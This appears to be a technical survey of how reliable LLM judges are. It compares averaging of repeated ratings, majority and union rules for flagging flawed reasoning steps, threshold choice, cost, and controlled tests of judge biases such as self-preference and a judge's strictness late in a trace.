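Eight calls raised accuracy by 9.8 points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano, and each model got just under 70% of its gain from the first three calls. Nano with eight calls was about as accurate as the full model with one, and cost 40% as much. The full model's eight calls cost only five times as much as one because Lail and Markham requested all eight ratings together and paid for the input once.

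Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved by a similar amount, from 72.3% to 82.7%. On the 183 mathematics examples, which are the closest to step judging, GPT-5.4 rose from 61.2% to 74.9% with eight calls, and Sonnet rose from 75.3% to 89.0%.

#### How much comes from ties

The share of GPT-5.4's examples that ended in a tie fell from 20.4% with one call to 4.5% with eight. Lail and Markham explain the fall as if a tie required all four averages to match, but under their scoring rule two equal scores at the top are enough. The breakdown below assumes that the tie rates refer to first place.

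| Result | One call | Eight calls |
|---|---|---|
| Good response wins outright | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Tie for first place | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Worse response wins outright | 7.9% | 14.0% |

Averaging therefore increased the share of examples in which a worse response won outright. Ties fell by 15.9 points, of which 9.8 went to the good response and 6.1 to a worse one. Because a tie always counts as an error, even breaking ties at random would have raised the score. If random tie-breaking had picked the good response half the time, accuracy would have been 81.9% with one call and 83.8% with eight, a gain of only about 2 points. If it had picked the good response a third of the time, because some ties involve three responses or leave out the good one, the gain would have been 4.5 points.

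When averaging breaks a tie, the result still contains real information about which response is better. For example, two responses might always get a 7 or an 8, with the better one getting an 8 in 60% of calls and the worse one in 30%. With one call each, they tie 46% of the time, the better one wins 42% of the time and the worse one 12%. Averaging eight calls each reduces ties to 9%, and the better one then wins 84% of the time and the worse one 7%. The variation between calls is useful here, because a judge that always rounded both scores to the same whole number would leave the responses tied however many calls the evaluator made.

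The result after two calls also suggests that finer resolution contributes to the gain. For GPT-5.4, 5.6 of the 9.8 points gained came from the second call alone. With binary verdicts, a majority vote over two calls is exactly as accurate on average as a single call if the evaluator breaks splits at random. But averaging two ratings from 1 to 10 can produce half points, which separate many responses that would otherwise tie.

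#### Limits of the result

Averaging also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy at temperature zero, where ratings can still vary. Accuracy was 72.5% with one call and 77.1% with eight. Higher temperatures increased the gain from averaging, while the accuracy of a single call stayed between 71% and 73%.

Adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters in each category, such as valid reasoning in mathematics, raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points beyond what it reached by averaging eight calls. The standard deviation between repeated ratings stayed at about 0.3 points, so the sentence seems to have corrected some of the systematic error that averaging does not remove. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, reached the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, with both the added sentence and eight calls.

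Lail and Markham switched the models' reasoning off throughout, though they still prompted the models for a short explanation before the rating. They note that reasoning may itself reduce the variation between calls, so repeated calls would add less. The gains may therefore be smaller for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose reasoning users cannot switch off. All the results come from a single round of data collection. Lail and Markham both work for Composo AI, an evaluation company.

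### Ratings that bunch near the top

Ties are common because judges use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve open-weight judges rate answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times each at temperature 0.7. For the most stable judges, 70% to 80% of ratings matched the answer's most common rating, compared with 40% to 50% for the least stable. On a scale from 1 to 10, some judges gave an average between 7 and 8 even to the answers that GPT-4 had judged the worse of two.

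On the 5-point scale, Llama 3.3 70B rated the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, gave both answers the same rating in 42.5%, and rated the preferred answer lower in 7.4%. On the 10-point scale, it still tied on 27% of pairs.

Stronger judges and longer scales do not necessarily prevent ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 rated answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67% of pairs were tied. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9% of cases, while its separate ratings of the same pairs tied in 59.8%.

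Girrbach and colleagues then replaced the written rating with an expected score calculated from token probabilities. They broke ties between written ratings at random, rather than penalising them as Lail and Markham's rule does. Average accuracy over ten sets of answer pairs still rose from 74% to 80% for Phi-4, from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1 70B, a model trained for judging, but it fell from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B. An evaluator therefore needs to test token probabilities on each model before switching to them.

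They also tried a yes-or-no question, which is closer to a step verdict. The judge answered whether a response was good, and its score was the probability of "yes". These scores ranked pairs about as well as the 10-point ratings, with average accuracies of 74% to 78% for the four general and specialised judges that could follow the prompt. The scores were worse at reproducing graded human or GPT-4 ratings, because most were close to 0 or 1. For Llama, their average correlation with those ratings was 0.53, compared with 0.61 for its written ratings.

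Averaging many calls can produce a fairly stable ranking. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) averaged 64 ratings for each solution to research-level mathematics problems. With OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models as judges, rankings from three different prompts correlated at 0.91 to 0.96. But two Qwen judges rated most solutions near the maximum of 10, so averaging more of their ratings would do little to distinguish those solutions.

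### Binary grades on algebra solutions

*Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?* (Bhandari and Pardos, 2025) tested majority voting on true-or-false grades. Six language models had written 18,000 worked solutions to 20 college algebra questions, and people had graded them all. Three OpenAI models received each solution along with the correct answer and judged whether the two matched. The table compares the grade from one call with the majority grade from ten calls.

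| Judge | One call | Majority of ten | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.42% | 94.47% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 92.26% | 93.07% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 90.64% | 91.93% | 14% |

These gains are a small fraction of Lail and Markham's and no larger than those from voting on SummaC's binary labels. A true-or-false grade cannot tie with a human label, so voting can help only by correcting wrong grades. Checking an answer against a key is also easier than ranking four responses, and a judge that is already right 94% of the time has little room to improve.

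On some questions, voting left errors in place. On question 6, GPT-4o agreed with the human graders 67.1% of the time with one call and 67.2% with ten. The graders had marked 17% of those solutions correct, but GPT-4o's majority vote accepted 45%. On question 16, voting lowered GPT-4.1-nano's agreement from 76.3% to 75.9%. On question 5, it raised the same model's agreement from 89.4% to 93.2%, so some of its errors there were random.

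On question 9, all three judges agreed with the graders about 90% of the time, with or without voting. The graders had accepted 89.6% of the solutions, and each judge accepted about 99%. The judges may share a systematic error, or the graders may have applied a requirement that the prompt did not mention. A person could find out which by rereading the disputed solutions, but not by calling the judges ten more times.

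### What a one-bit verdict discards

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured how much information a yes-or-no verdict loses compared with the token probability behind it. Three open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solved mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, then judged whether their own answers were correct. The measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The last column gives the share of answers for which the model's probability of "yes" was at most 0.02 or at least 0.98.

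| Judge and problems | AUC, verdict | AUC, token probability | Probability near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 75% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 68% |

For a binary verdict, the AUC is the average of the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. Qwen's AUC of 0.582 on GSM8K is therefore not far above guessing, but its token probabilities ranked the same answers well. The model often answered "yes" to a wrong solution, but with a slightly lower probability than it gave to a right one. An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens would be enough to recover this ranking, because limiting the data to those tokens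 changed its AUC by less than 0.0001.

Repeated calls would recover much less of it. If a judge answers "yes" with probability 0.98 or more, eight independent calls will all return "yes" at least 85% of the time. Distinguishing a probability of 0.99 from 0.999 takes hundreds of calls, whereas a single token probability shows the difference. However, these judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. A reasoning judge may reach different conclusions in different chains of thought, which would move the probability of "yes" further from 0 and 1 and make a small number of calls more informative.

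### Which gains carry over to step verdicts

When verdicts are 0 or 1, the expected score is the probability p that the judge flags the step, so comparing p with one half gives the same decision as taking the more likely verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi note this equivalence for judges that choose between two options. An evaluator who needs only a majority decision on each step therefore gains nothing from a finer-grained score. Averaging still corrects stray verdicts on steps that the judge usually gets right, but this gained at most 1.3 points in the algebra study.

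Averaging also breaks ties between binary verdicts, which helps when the evaluator ranks steps or traces. The example with ratings of 7 and 8 works the same way with verdicts of 0 and 1. If one call flags a flawed step with probability 0.6 and a correct step with probability 0.3, single verdicts leave the two tied 46% of the time, while averages over eight calls put the flawed step higher 84% of the time. This helps an evaluator who has to choose the best of several traces that passed a first check without a flag, or who can send only the fifty most doubtful steps to a person. The improvement is smaller if ties would otherwise be broken at random than if every tie would count as a failure.

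Setting the threshold on the average below one half could also help a judge like Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, which accepts too many answers but is slightly less confident about wrong ones. The lower threshold would catch more errors only if p is far enough from 0 for a few calls to produce a flag.

Both uses depend on verdicts that vary between calls. In Smyth and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same verdict in all eight calls for 91% of the reports. If a judge were equally consistent on steps, about nine steps in ten would average exactly 0 or 1 over eight calls, so many would still be tied. Ratings from 1 to 10 have more levels, so even a consistent judge can give different scores to answers that would get the same yes-or-no verdict.

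## Experiments on combining repeated verdicts on steps

In published experiments, majority voting has improved step verdicts little, while flagging a step if even one call marks it as wrong has raised scores considerably. The same set of calls can produce both results, so the choice of rule matters as much as the number of repeats.

### Majority votes against longer reasoning

Pandit and colleagues tested whether several quick verdicts can replace one careful one. They ran gpt-oss-20B, a small open-weight OpenAI model, 32 times on each Hard2Verify solution at low reasoning effort. To simulate a vote, they drew between 4 and 16 of those runs at random, took the majority label for each step and broke ties arbitrarily. They repeated the draw ten times for each number of votes.

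Balanced F1, the harmonic mean of error recall and acceptance rate, barely changed as the number of votes grew. Longer reasoning in a single call helped far more. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased balanced F1 from 59.7 to 70.9 for gpt-oss-20B and from 61.5 to 74.6 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-5 improved by 12.3%, which implies a rise from about 76 to 85.8.

Pandit and colleagues attribute the flat result to the sequential nature of checking steps, which means a judge gains more from extra time on each step than from several rushed attempts. Another, simpler explanation is that the judge flags many flawed steps less than half the time. The paper does not report error recall at low effort, but if gpt-oss-20B accepted about 93% of correct steps, as it did at high effort, its Balanced F1 of 59.7 implies that it flagged about 44% of flawed ones. A majority vote then catches more of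 the flawed steps that the judge usually flags and fewer of those it usually misses, and the two effects can cancel out.

The two explanations are compatible, since longer reasoning may work by raising p above one half on hard steps. Pandit and colleagues report only the majority vote over the 32 runs. Applying the union rule to the same runs would have shown how many of the missed errors at least one quick call had found.

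A majority vote can also make the accepted answers less reliable. In a worked example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 40% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of those whether it is called once or many times. On each call, it has a 75% chance of accepting some of the wrong answers and a 5% chance of accepting the rest. Among answers that a single call accepts, 56% are right. A majority vote over many calls lowers this to 50%, because it accepts all the wrong answers that had a 75% chance of being accepted on each call.

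### Three samples of one model

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues sampled gpt-oss-120b and Qwen's smaller qwen3.6-27b three times each on every Hard2Verify solution, at high reasoning effort and temperature 1. They applied the majority vote and the union rule to the same verdicts, and also tested two methods that use further calls.

*Consolidation* uses one more model call, whose input is the problem, the trace and every objection from the three samples. The prompt presents the objections as unverified leads and instructs the model to check each against the trace, merge duplicates and add any defects missing from the samples. It also states that the number of samples containing an objection is not evidence.

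In *deliberation*, the jurors debate under a moderator, here another instance of the same model. The moderator sees only the discussion, not the problem or the trace. It chooses which juror speaks next and what that juror should address, and the juror rereads the trace before replying. The debate ends when a full round brings no new argument, when all jurors agree or when the arguments start to repeat. The final verdict includes every defect that a majority endorsed, plus any that one juror raised and nobody contested. The second condition makes deliberation closer to the union rule than to a majority vote.

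| Judge and rule | Error recall | Precision | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, single samples | 52.3–55.3 | 84.6–86.6 | 67.3–69.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, majority of three | 52.4 | 87.2 | 67.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, union of three | 74.1 | 80.8 | 80.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, deliberation | 78.6 | 80.8 | 82.3 |
| qwen3.6-27b, single samples | 33.5–44.5 | 78.6–87.8 | 49.3–60.7 |
| qwen3.6-27b, majority of three | 37.9 | 88.9 | 54.5 |
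| qwen3.6-27b, union of three | 63.3 | 78.5 | 73.5 |
| qwen3.6-27b, deliberation | 60.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 |

For both models, the majority vote scored no better than a typical single sample, while the union rule raised Balanced F1 by more than ten points. Consolidation, which requires an extra call, scored 80.3 with gpt-oss-120b, about the same as the union rule.

Deliberation scored 2.1 points higher than the union rule for gpt-oss-120b and 1.0 point lower for qwen3.6-27b. These gaps are small for a test with 200 solutions, where the 95% margins on Wang and colleagues' mixed panels are about three points either way. The comparison also favours deliberation, which used about eleven calls per solution, while the union rule used three. Nobody has tested a union or a lower threshold over eleven independent calls. Deliberation returns a single list of defects with evidence and no duplicates, which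 may justify the extra calls if a person has to read it.

### What one flag out of three is worth

Readers can calculate from the published figures, to within a few steps, how many steps of each kind gpt-oss-120b flagged in none, one, two or all three of its samples.

| Samples that flagged the step | Flawed steps | Correct steps | Share flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 943 | 18% |
| One | 169 | 77 | 69% |
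| Two | 139 | 42 | 77% |
| Three | 270 | 18 | 94% |

On average, a single sample flags a third of the flawed steps in the "one" row and two thirds of those in the "two" row. Compared with a single sample, a majority vote catches about 56 fewer flawed steps in the "one" row and 46 more in the "two" row, so error recall falls slightly. The union rule catches all the flawed steps in both rows, about 160 more than a single sample, but it also raises the number of false flags from about 72 to 137.

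On Hard2Verify, steps with one flag are flawed 69% of the time, and steps with none are flawed 18% of the time. A majority vote treats the two groups the same, while averaging scores them 0.33 and 0. A fixed threshold of one half therefore loses the most useful distinction that the extra calls provide.

The table also gives a rare measure of how repeatable step verdicts are. Two samples of gpt-oss-120b disagree on about 15% of steps (26% of flawed steps and 7% of correct ones), and Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.61. If every flawed step were equally likely to be flagged, 10% of them would have received no flags from three samples, but 26% did. With more calls, the model would probably flag some of these steps, but it may never flag others.

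A single flag can be much less informative on another benchmark. Wang and colleagues repeated the test on DeltaBench, which labels whole sections of a trace. The union rule again raised Balanced F1, from 53.3–55.7 for single samples to 61.7, and deliberation scored 61.5. But the published rates imply that about 11% of DeltaBench's sections are flawed, and that a section with one flag out of three is flawed about 12% of the time, so a lone flag there carries almost no information.

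Balanced F1 still rose because bringing error recall and acceptance rate closer together can raise it, even when the change comes from flagging more sections almost at random. The plain average of the two rates is a better check. The union rule raised that average by about seven points on Hard2Verify but by only one or two on DeltaBench, where it also lowered overall accuracy from about 74% to 62%.

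### Choosing the threshold

The right threshold depends on how common flaws are and what each kind of mistake costs. Flagging a step is worthwhile when the chance that it is flawed exceeds

cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a missed flaw).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%, and one flag out of three is enough to reach it on Hard2Verify. If a false flag is four times as bad as a missed flaw, the cut-off is 80%, and only steps with three flags reach it. If a missed flaw is ten times as bad as a false flag, the cut-off is 9%. Even a step with no flags has a higher chance than that of being flawed, so a person should read every step.

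The percentages in the table depend on Hard2Verify's high share of flawed steps, 42%. If only 5% of steps were flawed and the judge behaved the same way, one flag out of three would mean a 14% chance of a flaw, and three flags would mean about 52%. An evaluator should therefore choose the threshold on labelled traces that resemble the ones the judge will grade:

1. Set aside some labelled traces, and keep all solutions to one problem on the same side of the split. Steps from one trace share errors, so splitting at random by step would make the threshold look better than it is.
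2. Run the judge k times on those traces, with the same prompt and the same k as in later use. "At least one flag" is a much looser rule with twelve calls than with three.
3. Count the missed flaws and false flags at each possible threshold, weight them by their costs and choose the cheapest.
4. Report the error rates from the other labelled traces, which played no part in the choice.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, show how much it can help to choose the threshold for rejection freely. Their judges accept or reject whole solutions, and the aim is to reject as many flawed solutions as possible while wrongly rejecting at most a fixed share of valid ones. A single verdict has no adjustable threshold, so if its false-rejection rate is above the limit, the only option is to accept everything. With repeated verdicts, the share of "reject"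 votes needed to reject a solution can be set to keep the false-rejection rate within the limit.

With a limit of 5% on Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b rejected 54.4% of the flawed solutions with a single call and 69.2% with a threshold on its votes. GPT-5-mini rejected 66.3% with a single call and 82.9% with a threshold. On Putnam100, a set of competition problems, neither model met the limit with a single call. Both met it with a threshold on their votes, where gpt-oss-120b rejected 38.4% of the flawed solutions and GPT-5-mini rejected 58.1%.

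These results somewhat overstate performance, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to measure it. Hard2Verify has only 42 flawless solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows at most two, and the threshold depends on very few cases. Nie and colleagues note that a small labelled sample could be used to set the threshold in practice.

The gain from extra votes also levelled off, so Nie and colleagues split the task in two. One set of calls searches the solution for possible errors at several levels of detail, and another checks each proposed error several times. The solution's score is the share of checks that confirm its most convincing error. With gpt-oss-120b and the same 5% limit, this method rejected 84.7% of the flawed solutions. The repeated checks address a narrower question, whether a particular proposed error is real, which the model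 answers more reliably.

### Silence and explicit verdicts

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues ask the model for a list of defects instead of a verdict on each step, so a 0 only means that the list leaves the step out. The model may have checked the step and found it sound, skipped it, or suspected an error but dropped it as too vague to report. An omission is therefore weaker evidence than an explicit "correct", but a majority vote counts both as votes to accept.

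This probably makes majority voting look worse than it would with explicit verdicts. When Pandit and colleagues required a yes or no on every step, gpt-oss-120B caught 61.7% of the flawed steps in one call, more than any of the three samples here. But this can't fully explain the flat results, because their majority votes used explicit verdicts and the results were flat too.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested the union rule with explicit verdicts in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*. They gave GPT-5.4 mini the Hard2Verify prompt up to eight times per solution and flagged a step if any run flagged it. Error recall reached around 90% after eight runs, but precision fell as they added runs. The union rule thus seems to work when the judge has to rule on every step, though they do not report a majority vote for comparison.

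Verdicts on whole proofs follow the same pattern. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the rules for combining verdicts on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems. The score from majority voting barely changed as they added calls, while the score from rejecting a proof after any single objection kept improving. They argue that any one call is unlikely to find an error, but that a model that finds one usually has a sound reason.

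They also checked by hand some of the apparent false alarms from a variant of their method that rereads the proof in smaller and smaller pieces.

| Judge | Critical error that the graders missed | Minor error | Unfounded objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

If this review is right, gold labels overstate how many wrong flags the union rule adds for strong judges, and an evaluator who uses them to tune a threshold will set it too high. Huang and colleagues have an interest in the result because it favours their method, but they published the cases. For the weak Qwen model, nearly all the extra flags were wrong.

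### Repeating one model or mixing several

Wang and colleagues also combined verdicts from different models, calling each model once. The table compares the Balanced F1 of these panels with that of three samples from gpt-oss-120b.

| Panel | Best single verdict | Majority | Union | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and four other strong models | 83.9 | 75.0 | 81.5 | 84.4 |
| The same panel without GPT-5.4 | 73.7 | 70.5 | 82.0 | 81.7 |
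| Five large open-weight models | 69.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Five small and medium open-weight models | 65.4 | 54.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, three samples | 69.3 | 67.4 | 80.2 | 82.3 |

Three samples of gpt-oss-120b did at least as well as five different open-weight models. The model gpt-oss-120b was the strongest member of the panel of small and medium models, where the other four scored between 50.6 and 58.6 alone. When Wang and colleagues cut that panel to three members, deliberation scored 76.8. The theoretical advantage of a mixed panel depends on its judges being about equally good, and here the other judges were weaker.

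The panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the open-weight GLM-5.2 provides better evidence for mixing models. Its members were closer in ability, and their union beat the best of them by more than eight points. However, Wang and colleagues did not test four calls to Opus 4.6, so part of that gain may come from making four calls rather than from using four models. They conclude only that large gains do not require diversity, and leave open whether diversity would add to them.

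The top row shows a case where combining verdicts lowered the score. Adding the four other models' flags to GPT-5.4's own raised error recall from 82.8% to 88.4% but lowered precision from 78.8% to 72.2%. A majority vote scored even lower because it discarded errors that only GPT-5.4 and one other model had found.

Majority voting performs worst when the panel's members miss most errors. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) found the same pattern in an unrelated setting, where automatic checks judged arrangements of objects. On the four tasks where the checks recognised fewer than a third of the good layouts on average, majority voting ranked last or second to last among the methods. It was fairly dependable when many of the checks were about equally informative.

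#### Cost

At July 2026 prices, judging all 200 solutions once with Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and gave a Balanced F1 of 73.7. Three samples of gpt-oss-120b cost $6.50 and scored 80.3 with consolidation, and cost $12.35 and scored 82.3 with deliberation. The union rule needs three of consolidation's four calls per solution, so it would have cost less than $6.50 for almost the same score.

The savings come from gpt-oss-120b's price per output token, which is about a fortieth of Opus 4.6's. Deliberation used 7.6 times as many tokens as the single Opus call, and those tokens would have cost about $480 at Opus prices. For an evaluator who wants to repeat a frontier judge, plain repeats with a tuned threshold are therefore worth trying before a debate.

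### A separate call for each step

An evaluator can judge a whole solution several times or use the same number of calls to judge each step once. *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, from March 2025, compared the two methods on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error. With seven or eight steps per solution, eight whole-solution calls take about as much compute as one call per step. The last column shows the methods combined, with a majority vote over eight calls for each step.

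| Judge | One call per solution | Majority of eight | One call per step | Eight calls per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 7B) | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.9 | 71.5 | 75.3 | 82.4 |

Separate calls scored higher than the vote for all four models, by 0.8 to 3.9 points. Combining the two gave the best scores but took about 60 calls per solution. For QwQ-32B, making eight times as many calls as the per-step method added another 2.7 points.

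Majority voting helped on ProcessBench but not on Hard2Verify, probably in part because of how ProcessBench is scored. The judge's answer is the earliest step it flags, so one stray flag on a correct step can make the answer wrong even if the judge also finds the real error. A majority vote is good at removing stray flags. ProcessBench's solutions are also easier to check, so the judge should flag more of their errors with a probability above one half.

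Barkallah and colleagues got a much less favourable result for separate calls on Hard2Verify, where they asked GPT-5.4 mini about one step at a time and showed it the full solution as context. The model flagged fewer steps than when it graded the whole solution at once, with higher precision but lower error recall. Under the union rule, judging steps separately took six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to reach the error recall of a single whole-solution call. Hiding the rest of the solution lowered both precision and recall, partly because the judge could no longer recognise steps that inherit an earlier error.

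Hard2Verify counts inherited errors as flaws, so a judge that checks one step per call must first find the mistake several steps back. In a whole-solution call, it can find the mistake once and then flag every step that depends on it. ProcessBench requires only the first error, so separate calls don't have this disadvantage there. Models also differ, so an evaluator would have to test both formats on the judge being used.

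### Repeating a frontier judge

Wang and colleagues called GPT-5.4 only once per solution, so their results don't show whether repeated verdicts would help it. Barkallah and colleagues ran the nearest test with a stronger model, using GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort to judge research-level proofs by AI systems. Mathematicians' referee reports had identified 24 errors in 16 proofs. The judge had to quote the faulty passage and explain the problem instead of labelling steps.

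A single run of GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors with a precision of 76%. Taking the union of findings from further runs added almost no recall, although this rule had worked well for GPT-5.4 mini on Hard2Verify. If GPT-5.5 missed an error once, it apparently missed it nearly every time. The estimate is rough because there were so few errors, but the result is what we should expect from systematic error, since under the union rule an error with even a modest chance of being flagged in each run would soon be flagged.

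Changing the task helped more than repeating it. GPT-5.5 first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and then checked the blocks separately. One run of this method found 66% of the errors at about the same precision, and repeating the block checks raised this to 71%.

No published experiment appears to have collected repeated verdicts from GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on labelled steps. Calling either model three times on each of a few dozen labelled traces would be enough to make a rough version of the table of flags above. If nearly all the missed errors were in the row with no flags, more calls to that model would be unlikely to help much under any threshold.

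## Controlled tests of bias

A controlled test of bias changes one feature of a text that should not affect its grade, such as the author's name, and checks whether the judge's verdict changes. It needs no gold labels, because the judge's verdict on the original text serves as the reference. If a feature changes the chance that the judge flags the text, it does so in every call, so the error is systematic.

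A verdict can also change by chance, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice. They define the *excess* as the share of verdicts that change with the feature minus the share that change when the prompt is repeated. If padding changes 10% of verdicts and repetition changes 4%, the excess is 6 percentage points. They call a judge biased only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points.

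The tests came from CALM, a catalogue of judge biases, and each judge picked the better of two answers. Two judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, date from 2024. The other five are from 2026: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B.

### Order between answers

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Lianmin Zheng et al., 2023) described three biases. Judges tended to prefer an answer because of its position, because it was longer, or because they had written it themselves.

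Order bias has almost disappeared from the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Swapping the two answers produced an excess of 37 and 21 points in the 2024 judges and at most 6 points in the 2026 judges. Other judges still have this bias. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping two summaries reversed 24% of gpt-oss-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's when the judges could not declare a tie. Those rates include reversals that would have occurred if the comparison had been repeated without a swap.

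This bias cannot affect a verdict on a single step, but the verdict can still depend on the step's length, its tone, its place in the trace, the author's identity, a visible final answer and verdicts on earlier steps.

### Length and tone

All five 2026 judges chose the better answer less often when Lukassen and colleagues padded it, even with a prompt to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padded answers. CALM's original test pads only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding appears robust.

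Other tests differ on the size and direction of length bias. Norman and colleagues measured a bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports values from −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers, to +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, which clearly preferred longer ones. None of these tests padded individual reasoning steps, so an evaluator would have to test their own judge on padded steps.

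No controlled test appears to have measured how a confident tone affects a judge. The closest is CALM's test of emotional tone, which rewrites an answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. Emotional tone biased the 2026 judges too. On questions with definite answers, padding and emotional rewrites together lowered their average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Step verdicts may be less sensitive to tone than these figures suggest. Both answers in that set were meant to be correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite can make an answer less clear, so part of the effect may be the judge reasonably marking down worse writing. Tone should matter less when the judge only has to decide whether 9 + 9 is 19.

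### The author's identity

Hiding the author's name does little to stop a judge from favouring its own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers. On 200 questions with the names hidden, judges placed their own answer an average of 1.24 positions higher than the other judges did, compared with 1.15 when the names were shown. The judges probably respond to something in the text, such as its style or choice of evidence.

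Names can still matter when they imply different levels of expertise. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini favoured answers labelled as an expert's over those labelled as an ordinary person's, and put answers of unknown origin last. The labels changed verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias.

Self-preference also affects binary verdicts. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models judge whether outputs met individual criteria that a program could check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate for failures by unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

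| Judge | Following instructions (IFEval) | Passing code tests (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 comes from a small number of errors, since 97% of its verdicts on code were correct. A strong model's mistakes may also be harder for any judge to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared outputs of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of four groups, while gpt-oss-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group. On instruction-following, only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

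The same mechanism could affect verdicts on reasoning steps. A model that treated a step as valid when writing it may well judge it valid in every repeated call.

### The step's place in the trace

The largest study of step verdicts found that a judge became much stricter towards the end of a trace. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) compared verdicts on 594,690 steps with the human labels in PRM800K, a collection of solutions to competition problems. The paper calls the judge GPT-5-mini, but its appendix gives the version as gpt-5.4-mini.

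| Part of the trace | Flawed according to people | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Second fifth | 7.7% | 11.7% |
| Third fifth | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 8.8% | 25.9% |
| Last fifth | 7.9% | 40.1% |

This correlation doesn't come from a controlled test, and late steps differ from early ones in other ways. For example, they tend to be longer, and the judge flagged 38% of steps with 200 to 500 characters, compared with 16% of steps with 100 to 200. But only 3% of all steps were longer than 200 characters, too few to explain the pattern in the last fifth.

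Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the judge becomes more likely to reject a step as the chain gets longer, or that it confuses the soundness of a step with the correctness of the final answer. It may also wrongly treat an early step as doubtful and then reject every step that builds on it. A controlled test would keep the step the same and vary only the amount of correct reasoning before it.

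### The final answer and earlier verdicts

No published experiment appears to have compared verdicts on reasoning steps with the final answer shown and hidden in otherwise identical traces. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) studies the reverse question, how visible reasoning affects a verdict on the answer.

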